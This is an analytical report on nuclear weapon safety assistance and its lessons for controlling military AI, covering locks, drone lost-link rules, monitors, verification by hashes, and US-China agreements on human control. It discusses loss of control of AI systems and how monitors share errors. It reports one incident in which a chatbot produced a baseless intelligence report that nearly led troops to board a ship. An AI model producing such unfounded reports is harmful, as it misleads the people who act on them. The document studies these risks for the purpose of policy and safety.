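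Their paper also shows how safety assistance can come to imply acceptance of a state's nuclear weapons. To explain why nobody was disarming these states, they wrote that "possessing nuclear weapons remains a nation's sovereign right". A diplomat trying to persuade Iran to stop its nuclear work would not have wanted that sentence in an official offer of help.

Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996), four officers on a fellowship at Harvard, proposed in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* that the United States help only after a country had acquired weapons and other options had failed. Because of this timing, they saw no violation of nonproliferation policy. They argued that short-term help would reduce the risk of an accident and bring leverage that could later slow, stop or even reverse the spread of nuclear weapons.

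Neither claim is very secure. A government deciding whether to build the bomb can look ahead and see that help will follow. Suppose it would gain $V$ from having the bomb, after the cost of building it and any sanctions, and expects to lose $L$ through accidents, theft or unauthorised use. Without help it builds if $V$ is greater than $L$. If help removes a share $s$ of the expected losses, it builds if

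$$V > (1-s)L$$

The promise of help therefore changes the decision only when

$$(1-s)L < V < L$$

If $L$ is 10 and help would halve it, only governments that put $V$ between 5 and 10 would change their minds. Pakistan in 1998, whose hostile neighbour had just tested, was probably far above that range. Official acceptance might also raise $V$ by easing sanctions, which would bring more countries into that range. The size of the effect depends on how many governments are undecided and how closely they watch what happens to others.

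Some governments have been undecided about nuclear weapons. *Accommodating Proliferation* (Bell, 2004), a Canadian officer's student paper, lists Argentina and Brazil, which stopped short of the bomb; South Africa, which dismantled its weapons; and Libya, which gave up its programme in December 2003. Bell nevertheless wanted to go further than the Americans. He argued that Western powers should formally recognise selected new nuclear states and help keep their arsenals safe, if the international community judged that their weapons made a region more stable. Critics of safety assistance fear that it will turn into this kind of policy.

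The leverage argument has the same weakness as the conditions on aid to Russia, because a donor that stops helping raises the risk to itself as well. No published account shows that American help gave Washington any influence over the size of Pakistan's arsenal.

Pakistan's case is also weak evidence that help weakened pressure for limits. After the 1998 tests, the United States imposed sanctions and urged both India and Pakistan to sign the test ban treaty. President Bush waived the sanctions on 22 September 2001 because he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan after the 11 September attacks. The pressure had therefore ended before most of the security equipment could have arrived. The equipment programme was also secret, which limited its value as a public reward. In 2008 the United States gave India a much clearer endorsement by persuading nuclear exporters to open civilian trade with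 it, although India had never joined the NPT.

### When to condemn, strike or assist

The military papers argued for assistance without saying precisely when it would work better than the alternatives. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, used formal models to compare three American options. Washington could strike a new nuclear state's weapons, keep condemning the state in the hope that it would disarm, or give up on disarmament and help make the weapons safe. Feaver and Niou began with a side effect of the NPT system, which denies countries critical materials and so makes those that defy it more likely to build unsafe arsenals.

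In their analysis the right choice depends on three things:

1. American preferences, which can be "purist" or "pragmatist" about proliferation;
2. the other state's size, its affinity with the United States and its tolerance of risk;
3. how far it has got, from the period before it has a weapon, through weaponisation and deployment, to full deployment.

The stage matters because a country without a weapon might still turn back, and it has nothing for a lock to protect, so helping it risks much and achieves little. Once it has deployed weapons, persuasion has probably failed, attacking it has become more dangerous, and an accident is possible. Feaver and Niou's stages also raise a question about the Harvard officers' proposal to help once proliferation "has already occurred". A country with a few undeployed weapons has already proliferated, but help at that stage might enable it to deploy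 them.

Feaver and Niou analysed the case of a small enemy of the United States, using North Korea as the example. They treated it as a signalling game, in which each side is unsure what type of opponent it faces and tries to work this out from the opponent's actions. Such a game can have several equilibria, or stable outcomes. North Korea prefers the one in which the United States never attacks, whatever its type. The United States prefers the one in which North Korea never deploys, whatever its type. Each side therefore tries to push the other towards the equilibrium it prefers.

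In a contest like this, North Korea could take an offer of safety help as evidence that Washington had ruled out an attack, and deploy with more confidence. The same offer to a friendly state would reveal much less, because that state was not expecting an attack. This may help explain why the United States could send fences to Pakistan, which it classed as an ally, while nobody seriously proposed doing the same for North Korea.

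Feaver and Niou derived their model's results from assumptions rather than past cases. The model also treats the United States as a single actor with steady preferences. But in 1998 and again after 2001, American scientists and diplomats disagreed about helping Pakistan, and the two camps could fairly be called "purists" and "pragmatists".

### Limits in each case

The American cases differ in whether limits already existed and in whether Washington made them a condition.

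| Case | Limits in force at the time | Limits as a condition of help |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63: the idea of a lock | None until the test ban of August 1963 | No |
| Russia, from 1992: destroying missiles | START, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 | Yes, in law, with waivers later |
| Russia, from 1992: moving and storing warheads | START covered missiles and bombers, not stored warheads | Only the general conditions in the law |
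| Russia, from 1994: WSSX | START | No |
| Pakistan, from 2001: guards, fences and training | None | None published |
| China, 1990s: protecting nuclear material, with locks withheld | None on the size of its arsenal | No |

The United States has never given complicated help to a rival with which it had no arms agreement. The Soviet Union received only an idea, Pakistan was formally an ally, and Russia received help while a treaty limited its missiles and bombers.

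Arms limits may make deeper safety help possible. A treaty gives both sides inspectors, definitions and officials who know each other, and it reassures the donor that the recipient will not use safer weapons to build a larger force. But limits and deeper help may have coincided only because the Soviet collapse made Moscow more willing to accept both. With only one such recipient, nobody can separate these explanations.

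WSSX shows that an arms control treaty can matter to safety cooperation without being a condition for it, because American officials could already count Russia's launchers.

### After New START

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The pandemic stopped its inspections, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said that he could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the caps. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

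By then almost no safety assistance remained, because Russia had ended nearly all the joint security work on its territory at the end of 2014. The arms limits lasted eleven years longer. This counts against the view that limits depend on safety cooperation, and also against the view that a treaty keeps such cooperation going.

Military contacts did not track the treaty's status either. The United States and Russia suspended their high-level military dialogue in 2021, while New START was in force. They agreed to restore it on the day the treaty expired, during talks in Abu Dhabi that also covered a settlement of the war in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The state of the wider relationship seems to explain both decisions better than the treaty does.

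Talks on new limits have gone worse. Putin offered to keep to the old caps for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. Trump wants a treaty that includes China, which refuses to join. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, calling a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Russia wants Britain and France counted too. These disputes are about relative advantage, which McDonnell identified as an obstacle to cooperation, and better cooperation on safety would not settle them.

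The Kremlin said in February that both sides saw the need for quick talks. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue in the current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 20 October he called the lack of any treaty extremely dangerous (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026). Russia gains from appearing to be the side that wants to negotiate, so these statements are better evidence that no talks had begun than of who was to blame.

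On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

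The declaration could become a first step towards limits, or it could let three leaders claim progress on nuclear danger without agreeing any limit on their arsenals. The comparison with 1971 supports the more pessimistic view. When Washington and Moscow signed their agreement on accidents, they were already negotiating over missiles, and they made specific promises about what each would report and when. That agreement has no expiry date, so it did not lapse with New START, but China is not a party to it. The three governments could give their new dialogue some content by extending those promises to China, and none of them would have to reveal how many warheads it has.

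## What would be the equivalent of a weapon lock for military AI?

American officials explained their nuclear weapon locks, called Permissive Action Links (PALs), to the Soviet Union in one speech and a few conversations, without making Soviet bombs more powerful. Jason Matheny, an American specialist in technology and security, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". Ideally, it would be as easy to explain to a rival as the first PALs were and would add as little to the rival's military strength.

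Matheny was the founding director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress. In a January 2021 draft of its final report, the commission proposed that the Pentagon and the Energy Department fund research on features to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. It added that the United States could, "if appropriate", share these methods with Russia and China to prevent the spread of certain autonomous weapons or the loss of control over them. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised, in ways they cannot promptly stop.

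The commission wrote in a footnote that it was unclear whether AI had an equivalent of PALs, meaning a technology that would make unauthorised or accidental escalation less likely without also greatly improving the weapon's performance. If someone developed one, the government would have to decide case by case whether to share it. The footnote also dated the American sharing of PAL technology to the 1970s, although the disclosures took place between 1961 and 1963 and conveyed only the principle. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a summary published with the final report, kept the research proposal but left out the sentence about Russia and China. Because it is only a summary, the omission may not mean that the commissioners had changed their minds.

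### Unauthorised people and unauthorised acts

An armed drone, like a nuclear bomb, needs protection against thieves and disobedient soldiers, and engineers already know how to provide it. The drone's computer can reject any order without a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. As with a PAL, the method can be public as long as the key stays secret. Much of the world already relies on cryptography whose methods are public. In 2001 NIST, the American standards agency, adopted an encryption method by two Belgian designers after an open competition, and people in almost every country now use it.

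A rival would still want to write its own software. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch, and governments have reason for similar worries about published cryptography. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had put a weakness into one American cryptographic standard, which the standards agency NIST later withdrew.

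Operators also have to prevent a military AI system from doing things that nobody authorised. A PAL controls whether a bomb can be armed, and the bomb makes no choices after that. An autonomous drone's software may keep choosing routes and identifying objects for hours after a commander with a valid key has launched it. A lock that keeps out unauthorised users would not stop the drone from mistaking a bus for a missile launcher and killing the passengers.

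Other devices in an American warhead are a better model for this problem. Like an environmental sensing device (ESD), a simple, separate circuit could disable a drone's weapons outside an approved area and time, whatever the AI software recommends. The drone could also disarm itself when its sensors disagree, much as a weak link disables a warhead in a fire.

Like two strong links, a monitor of this kind and the system it watches have to fail independently, which is hard to achieve if the developers trained both on the same images. Suppose the drone's target recognition makes one error in 1,000 identifications and the monitor repeats half of those errors. Both are then wrong together once in 2,000 identifications, so the monitor only halves the rate of uncaught errors.

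Some military AI has no arming step for a lock to block. Horowitz and Scharre, in a 2021 study for CNAS, a Washington think tank, point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike missiles or submarines. One army may use it to fly drones, sort satellite images and suggest targets to staff officers. A lock on the drones would not stop an officer with only 30 seconds to decide from accepting a bad suggestion.

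### Reliability makes a weapon better

A PAL adds nothing to a bomb's yield, and insensitive explosive would have reduced the Trident missile's range. But for an autonomous weapon, avoiding the wrong target and hitting the right one are largely the same skill, so a donor that helps a rival with the first also makes the rival's weapons more effective.

Let $a$ be the share of attacks in which a drone picks the right target, and suppose that help from a donor raises it to $a'$. Wrong attacks fall by the share

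$$1-\frac{1-a'}{1-a}$$

and the rival's force becomes more effective by the factor

$$\frac{a'}{a}$$

If help raises the accuracy of a rival's drones from 80 to 95 per cent, wrong attacks fall by three-quarters, which protects many bystanders. But 100 improved drones also hit as many correct targets as about 119 of the old ones, so the rival's effective force grows by nearly a fifth. If help instead raises accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent, wrong attacks fall by 80 per cent and effective force grows by only about 4 per cent. Sharing a reliability method with a rival whose weapons already work well is therefore mostly a safety measure. The military gain is larger when the weapons are less accurate, which is also when help would prevent the most errors.

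The calculation leaves out how often the rival uses its drones. Commanders may leave an inaccurate drone in its hangar but send a more accurate one out every day. The break-even condition for nuclear readiness addresses the same problem. RAND raises this concern about China, comparing safety technology to seat belts and brakes that let a driver go faster. A more trustworthy system is more likely to be used in military roles, where it could make China a stronger competitor or, if it is still unreliable, set off a crisis.

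Some safety measures slow a weapon down. If an operator must approve each target, a drone attacks later and sometimes misses its chance. Recommending this gives the rival almost no military capability, but the rival also has less military reason to do it. NSCAI expected competition to push designers towards weapons that react faster and leave people less time to oversee them. Political leaders who worry about disobedient officers may still want to require approval for drone strikes. Kennedy's PAL order addressed a similar danger, that someone might use a weapon without his consent.

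### Software that anyone can copy, and companies that own it

Unlike a stolen bomb, a drone's software can be copied and run on as many drones as the thief can build, and the thief may be able to change the rules it follows. NSCAI called AI algorithms "inherently transmissible" and expected governments to have particular trouble controlling makeshift weapons assembled from commercial parts. A lock in an army's own drones does not protect against drones that a militant group builds for itself.

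Easy copying also helps a willing state adopt a safety measure. Fitting a better lock to a nuclear weapon means modifying the weapon, whereas an air force that accepts a new safety rule could install it across a fleet of drones with a software update, if the hardware allows it. But the donor cannot take a method back or keep the rival from passing it to other countries.

Government laboratories designed the American PALs, so officials could decide what to disclose. AI expertise is mostly outside government. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* notes that most computing expertise in the United States is in universities and private companies. So Washington cannot simply send the relevant engineers to a seminar, as Sandia did with Russia in 1993, and it may not know which methods a company has.

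American companies hesitate to work even with one another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears at leading AI developers that joint safety work could bring antitrust scrutiny, and reports that one of them, Anthropic, has asked regulators to clarify what the law allows. A company with these fears would want clear legal protection before comparing safety methods with a Chinese competitor. But companies and universities publish a lot of safety research, and a Chinese military engineer can already read much of it without any government's permission.

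### Which measures a rival could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the security risks and benefits of cooperation depend on the specific area of AI safety. RAND makes a rougher distinction, suggesting that the United States may be safer avoiding technical subjects and discussing matters such as risk management and incident reporting instead.

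A donor can sort the options by what the rival would learn about the donor's systems and what new abilities it would gain. These ratings are judgements, and details could change any of them.

| Measure | What the rival learns about the donor | Capability it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that only humans decide on nuclear use | A policy that the donor can announce publicly | None |
| Approval and recall procedures | Who must agree to an attack, and roughly how quickly | Very little |
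| Incident reports | That a type of system failed in certain conditions | Little, if the report leaves out the repair |
| Test protocols | Which conditions worry the donor | Some, because tests expose faults that engineers can fix |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | What the donor can measure | Potentially large, if the rival trains on the test |
| Interpretability research | How the donor studies its models | Usually small, occasionally large |
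| Training methods | How the donor builds its models | Large, unless the method is already public |

#### Human decisions over nuclear use

NSCAI recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus on this and cites the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024. Other governments cannot verify such a statement. The commission called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, but thought such statements could still help because countries would have less reason to automate their own systems if they were confident that others were not doing so.

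That label does not fit the commission's own argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, so confidence in the other side would not change its choice. The argument requires an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep the rule as long as the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs in each game, using invented numbers.

| This state's choice | Rival keeps humans in control | Rival automates |
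|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control, either game | 3 | 0 |
| Automate, assurance game | 2 | 1 |
| Automate, prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |

Let $q$ be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival keeps humans in control. Keeping humans in control itself is worth $3q$ on average. In the assurance game, automating is worth $2q + (1-q) = 1+q$, so the state should keep humans in control if

$$3q > 1+q$$

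which means $q$ above one half. A statement that raises its confidence from 40 to 60 per cent changes its best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, automating is worth $4q + (1-q) = 1+3q$, which is more than $3q$ however much the state trusts its rival.

The assurance game is the more plausible description, since a mistaken automated launch would probably bring retaliation against the country that launched. But a state can also want automation for reasons that have little to do with the other side's choice. The Soviet Union feared losing its leadership in an attack, and NSCAI noted that some leaders may trust machines more than officers to carry out a launch order. An American promise would not remove either motive.

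Statements might also correct false beliefs. NSCAI cited public reports that Russia had installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation, but Podvig found that the system, Perimeter, never worked that way. Russia had not officially explained it, so American advisers were still relying on press accounts decades later.

#### Procedures, reports and tests

Armies could share approval procedures, much as the Soviet Union reportedly received a film about the two-person rule in the 1960s. An army can explain that two people must approve a strike, or that a commander can call back a drone in flight, without describing the drone. NSCAI suggested a more ambitious version, in which Washington, Moscow and Beijing would agree to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems. In certain situations, automated action would have to stop until a person intervened. The governments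 would need to agree on those situations, and a rival might learn from the talks where an army was least willing to slow down.

In January 2025, RAND noted that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and that the United States could learn from how these schemes had worked in practice. Military reports would be more sensitive because they could reveal where a weapon was operating. A country could leave out the location and still usefully report, for example, that a drone's target recognition failed when snow covered the vehicles. This would warn its rival about a fault that the rival's own drones might share, but it would also reveal a weakness, so the country would probably report the fault only after fixing it.

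Governments could also agree in advance how to handle encounters between their autonomous military systems. NSCAI proposed an autonomous incidents agreement based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. Because such rules cover visible behaviour, each side can check whether the other is following them.

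Sharing test protocols reveals somewhat more. A rival's engineer who learns that the American military tests drones against jamming, fog and decoys can run the same tests and fix the faults they expose, which makes the rival's drones safer and more effective in combat. The donor can reveal less by naming the types of test without giving the pass marks or its own results.

#### Evaluations, interpretability and training

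RAND gives three examples of safety work that can also raise capability, each in a different way. The first is a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which might consist of practice networks and a program that scores each attempt to break in. A safety team runs the test once to learn how dangerous the model is. Another developer could run it thousands of times and adjust the model after each success, which would train the model to hack. Two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a "red line", RAND's term for the level of ability that should cause alarm, and each writing its own test.

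Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, to give developers evidence that it is safe. RAND says that in a few cases this research has inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems, which made the systems more efficient but no safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers because export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful in this way, so an official who has to approve each exchange has little basis for deciding.

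RAND's remaining example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce outputs that people rate more highly. Developers use it to make models follow human values, but it works for any values, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. A general could also use it to make a planning system follow his orders more closely. RLHF shows that a safety method can be a general-purpose tool, but it is a poor example of something Washington could withhold, because American researchers published it years ago and developers around the world use it.

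Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods without help. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. Its argument applies to new, unpublished methods, which companies are also least willing to share. For published methods, the question is whether engineers from the two countries should work on them together. Ding's theory suggests that for complicated techniques, they would need an existing working relationship.

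Engineers from rival countries could cooperate on equipment around an AI model while keeping the model itself secret, as in TOBOS, the project to monitor Russian warheads inside closed containers. They could work on a recorder that logs what a drone's computer orders it to do, or a circuit that cuts power to the weapons when the drone leaves its area. Each country would build its own equipment. Such equipment would do little for a system that only gives advice, and a recorder cannot show why the software made a mistake.

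### When an armed drone loses its link

Take an armed drone whose operator must approve each target by radio. Jamming, weather or a broken aerial can cut the link, and the drone's software needs instructions for that case. Suppose an air force adopts four rules:

1. If the drone has received no signal with a valid signature for 30 seconds, it may not begin an attack.
2. Any approval that the operator gave before the break expires.
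3. The drone flies home along a set route, or comes down in an empty area with its weapons disarmed if it can't get there.
4. When the link returns, the operator must identify himself again and approve each target afresh.

Approvals expire in case the situation changes. An operator may approve an attack on a lorry and then lose contact, and ten minutes later the lorry may be parked outside a school. The operator also has to identify himself again after losing contact, which makes it harder for someone else to take over the drone during the break.

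How much a rival gains from hearing about these rules depends on the detail.

| What the rival hears | Gain in safety | Military gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Without contact, our drones do not attack and fly home" | It can write a similar rule and interpret a stray drone better | It knows that jamming may send the drones home |
| The 30-second limit, the routes and the landing areas | Almost none beyond the sentence above | It knows where to wait for the drones |
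| The software | A working version of the rules | Possibly a way to navigate without radio contact, which also helps an attacker |

The sentence gives the rival most of the safety benefit. It reveals nothing about the drone's range, sensors or weapons, and the rival's engineers need no American code to follow it. But sharing it is riskier for the donor than the 1962 speech about locks was. Knowing that American bombs had locks did not help a Soviet commander stop American crews from using the bombs, whereas knowing the drone rule gives a commander more reason to jam the link. He may already have had that reason, since he can watch what happens to drones that lose contact.

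Jamming also gives the air force a reason to drop the rule. If the enemy can send the air force's drones home by cutting the link, the air force may want drones that can finish an attack alone. Armies on both sides of the war in Ukraine have added automatic guidance to drones partly for this reason. A rival that is told about the rule in peacetime can't be sure the air force will keep it in war.

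The rule could be more valuable in a crisis, before anyone has started shooting. Suppose a drone crosses the border in silence, and the rival's commander thinks it is equally likely to be lost or attacking. He believes that 95 per cent of lost drones turn for home under the rule, and that 10 per cent of attacking drones turn back for some other reason. If he sees it turn, the chance that it is an attacker is

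$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.10$$

so he can afford to wait. It is also hard for an attacker to exploit his patience, because a drone that flies home has given up its attack, though it might have been spying.

If the drone keeps going, the chance that it is an attacker rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95$$

Once a commander knows the rule, a lost drone that breaks it because of a software failure looks much more hostile than it otherwise would. A government that announces the rule before its drones reliably follow it could therefore make an accident more dangerous. It should first test that its drones follow the rule and tell the rival, preferably over a direct line, what to expect if one fails to.

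### A certificate of safe practice

A government could include the drone rule in a certificate of safe practice, a signed public statement of how it controls its armed AI systems. The defence minister might certify, for example, that only people can authorise nuclear use, that testers independent of the developers have examined every type of armed drone in service, that crews have tried the recall signal on each type within the past year, and that a named office investigates every loss of control.

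A rival reading the certificate would learn which safeguards exist, who is responsible for them and what the government is willing to state in public. After an incident, it could ask better questions, such as what the named office had found. Its safety engineers could cite the certificate when arguing that their own military should do as much.

The closest published equivalent is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets out how it develops, tests and approves autonomous weapons. NSCAI wrote in 2021 that Russia and China had published nothing equivalent and that their procedures were secret, "if they exist at all". A directive tells officials what they must do, but in a certificate a minister would vouch that they had done it.

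The wording would have to be more exact than "committed to", the phrase used in the American law on aid to Russia. For example, a minister could certify that crews tested a recall signal this year, which is specific enough to be true or false.

#### Why it reveals no numbers, targets or missions

A statement such as "every armed drone in service has passed an independent test" can be true whether a country has ten drones or ten thousand. By contrast, an arms limit, such as a cap on missiles, is useless until each side knows how many the other has.

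The same reasoning covers targets and missions. An approval rule describes how someone decides to attack without specifying the target, and it applies in the same way to a drone guarding a port and one preparing an invasion.

A carelessly drafted certificate could still reveal military secrets. If the government issued one for each drone, a rival could count the drones. A list of certified types could reveal a secret one, and if a type suddenly disappeared from the list, a rival might infer that it had a serious fault. The government could avoid most of these leaks by certifying practices rather than weapons and by renewing the certificate on a fixed date each year.

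#### How a rival might check it

NSCAI judged that arms control of AI weapons was technically impossible to verify at the time, because inspectors would need short-notice access to the code. It thought the United States should look for ways to show that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details. One idea was for weapons to produce records of their operation that others could authenticate and inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation.

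One way to do this uses a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters the file:

1. The drone records each flight, including every order and every approval.
2. After the flight, the owner calculates a hash of the record and gives only the hash to the rival.
3. After a suspicious incident, the owner shows inspectors the record of that flight.
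4. The inspectors calculate the hash again and compare it with the one they already hold.

The hash reveals nothing useful about the flight, and if the record matches it, the owner has not rewritten the record since handing the hash over. But the owner could have recorded false data or never reported the flight. The rival could also count the hashes to estimate the number of flights, unless the owner added dummy ones. Hashes would give a rival more confidence about one disputed flight than about the whole air force.

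#### Certificates and promises of restraint

A certificate would not tell a rival whether it was safe from deliberate attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if other countries came to believe that American AI would let the United States dominate them. Those countries might take extreme preventive action, even if the technology could never do what they feared. The United States could try to lower that risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

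Such a promise concerns what a government will do on purpose, so keeping it could mean giving up missions or weapons the government wants, which brings it close to an arms limit. The certificate covers only what happens against the government's wishes, so a government could sign it while planning to use its drones aggressively. Good American controls might even be bad news for a rival that fears an attack, because drones that reliably obey orders are more useful to an attacker.

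A government can also abandon a promise faster than a practice. A president can change his intentions overnight without anyone outside noticing, but an army that drops its approval rules has to rewrite manuals, change software and retrain crews, which takes longer and gives a foreign intelligence service more to notice.

Imbrie and Kania, in a CSET brief on AI safety among the great powers, want governments to be more open about both their capabilities and their policies. A certificate discloses only policies. A government that won't discuss what its weapons can do would find that easier to sign, but a rival planning its defences would still have to rely on spies to learn what those weapons can do.

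## What have the United States and China agreed on AI safety?

By late November 2026 the United States and China had made two promises about human control and had agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents. The first promise, made in writing in November 2024, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second covers military decisions more broadly, but it is publicly known only from an American official's account of a private meeting. The agreement to report incidents is the closest to nuclear safety assistance, because a government can report a failure without giving up any capability.

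| Date | Step | Safety, restraint or neither | Military systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Neither: no agreement | No commitment |
| November 2024 | Promise of human control over nuclear use | Restraint | Yes, but only the nuclear decision |
| July 2025 | Separate national plans | Neither: nothing agreed jointly | The American plan promotes military AI |
| May 2026 | Agreement to hold a dialogue | Neither yet | No reported commitment |
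| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Safety | Unclear, because "incident" has no definition |
| November 2026 | Spoken understanding on military decisions | Restraint | Yes, with unclear scope |

### Geneva, Lima and two national plans

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to start them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

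On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, so the main change was that China had joined them.

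The promise is a form of restraint because it limits how each country may use AI, although its purpose is to prevent a catastrophic mistake. It covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still use AI to interpret radar signals or rank a leader's options.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, faster military use of AI and resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies. Days later China published a competing plan for global AI governance centred on the United Nations and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Both plans called for assessing the dangers of advanced models, but neither government made any commitment to the other.

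### A dialogue run by economic officials

Before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Chinese analysts expected the presidents to discuss ways of communicating about military AI risks, and thought they might also discuss the 2024 nuclear understanding in more detail, according to the South China Morning Post. The result was more modest. The two leaders endorsed what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and after the summit their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

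Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in New York in September, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Putting economic officials in charge gave the dialogue a regular meeting and senior attention, but these officials do not run either country's armed forces or weapons laboratories.

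Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced an agreement on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry described a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described much the same arrangement but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had not explained what would count as an incident.

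That omission matters because the two sides disagree about who should decide. At the talks before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business and technology site, describes a dispute over whether one government could set the threshold for an alert alone. China insisted on equal treatment. The commentary adds that China had not clearly said who would handle its end of the channel.

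The White House also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip export controls were not on the agenda. The September agreement therefore concerns safety and does not restrict the models either country may build.

### What Trump and Xi said about military AI

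Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The first of those descriptions would cover a drone choosing a single lorry as its target, whereas the second might apply only to something like a missile strike on a base. Neither specifies whether a person must approve each attack or whether launching the drone counts as human involvement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require an operator to approve each target. On a strict reading of his promise, Trump promised Xi more than his own armed forces'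 rules required.

It is also unclear what Xi thinks he agreed to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement after the talks included the leaders' understanding. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had called for AI to remain "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but the passage does not mention military use. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima promise was narrower, but both governments had put it in writing.

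An episode during the American conflict with Iran in the spring of 2026 suggests that a rule about human involvement may not be enough. According to Huxiu's retelling of a CNN story based on four sources, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops prepared to board. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report, concluded that it was baseless and had the operation stopped. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said he was not aware of the matter.

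If the report is accurate, people were involved at every stage. An analyst asked the question, officers ordered the operation and troops were about to carry it out. Without an independent check of the evidence, the Americans would have satisfied Bessent's rule and still boarded a Chinese ship by mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war. The cargo ship incident is a good candidate for such a scenario.

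The Huxiu commentary suggests that the near miss led to the September channel, on the grounds that CNN published its story two days before the New York talks. That timing is weak evidence, because the two governments had agreed to a dialogue months before the story appeared, and neither has linked the near miss to the channel.

### The exchange due in November

Separately from the leaders' meeting, officials were due to resume their dialogue by the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as due, so the Shenzhen summit does not seem to have replaced it. It remains unconfirmed whether officials met on the 27th and, if so, what they produced.

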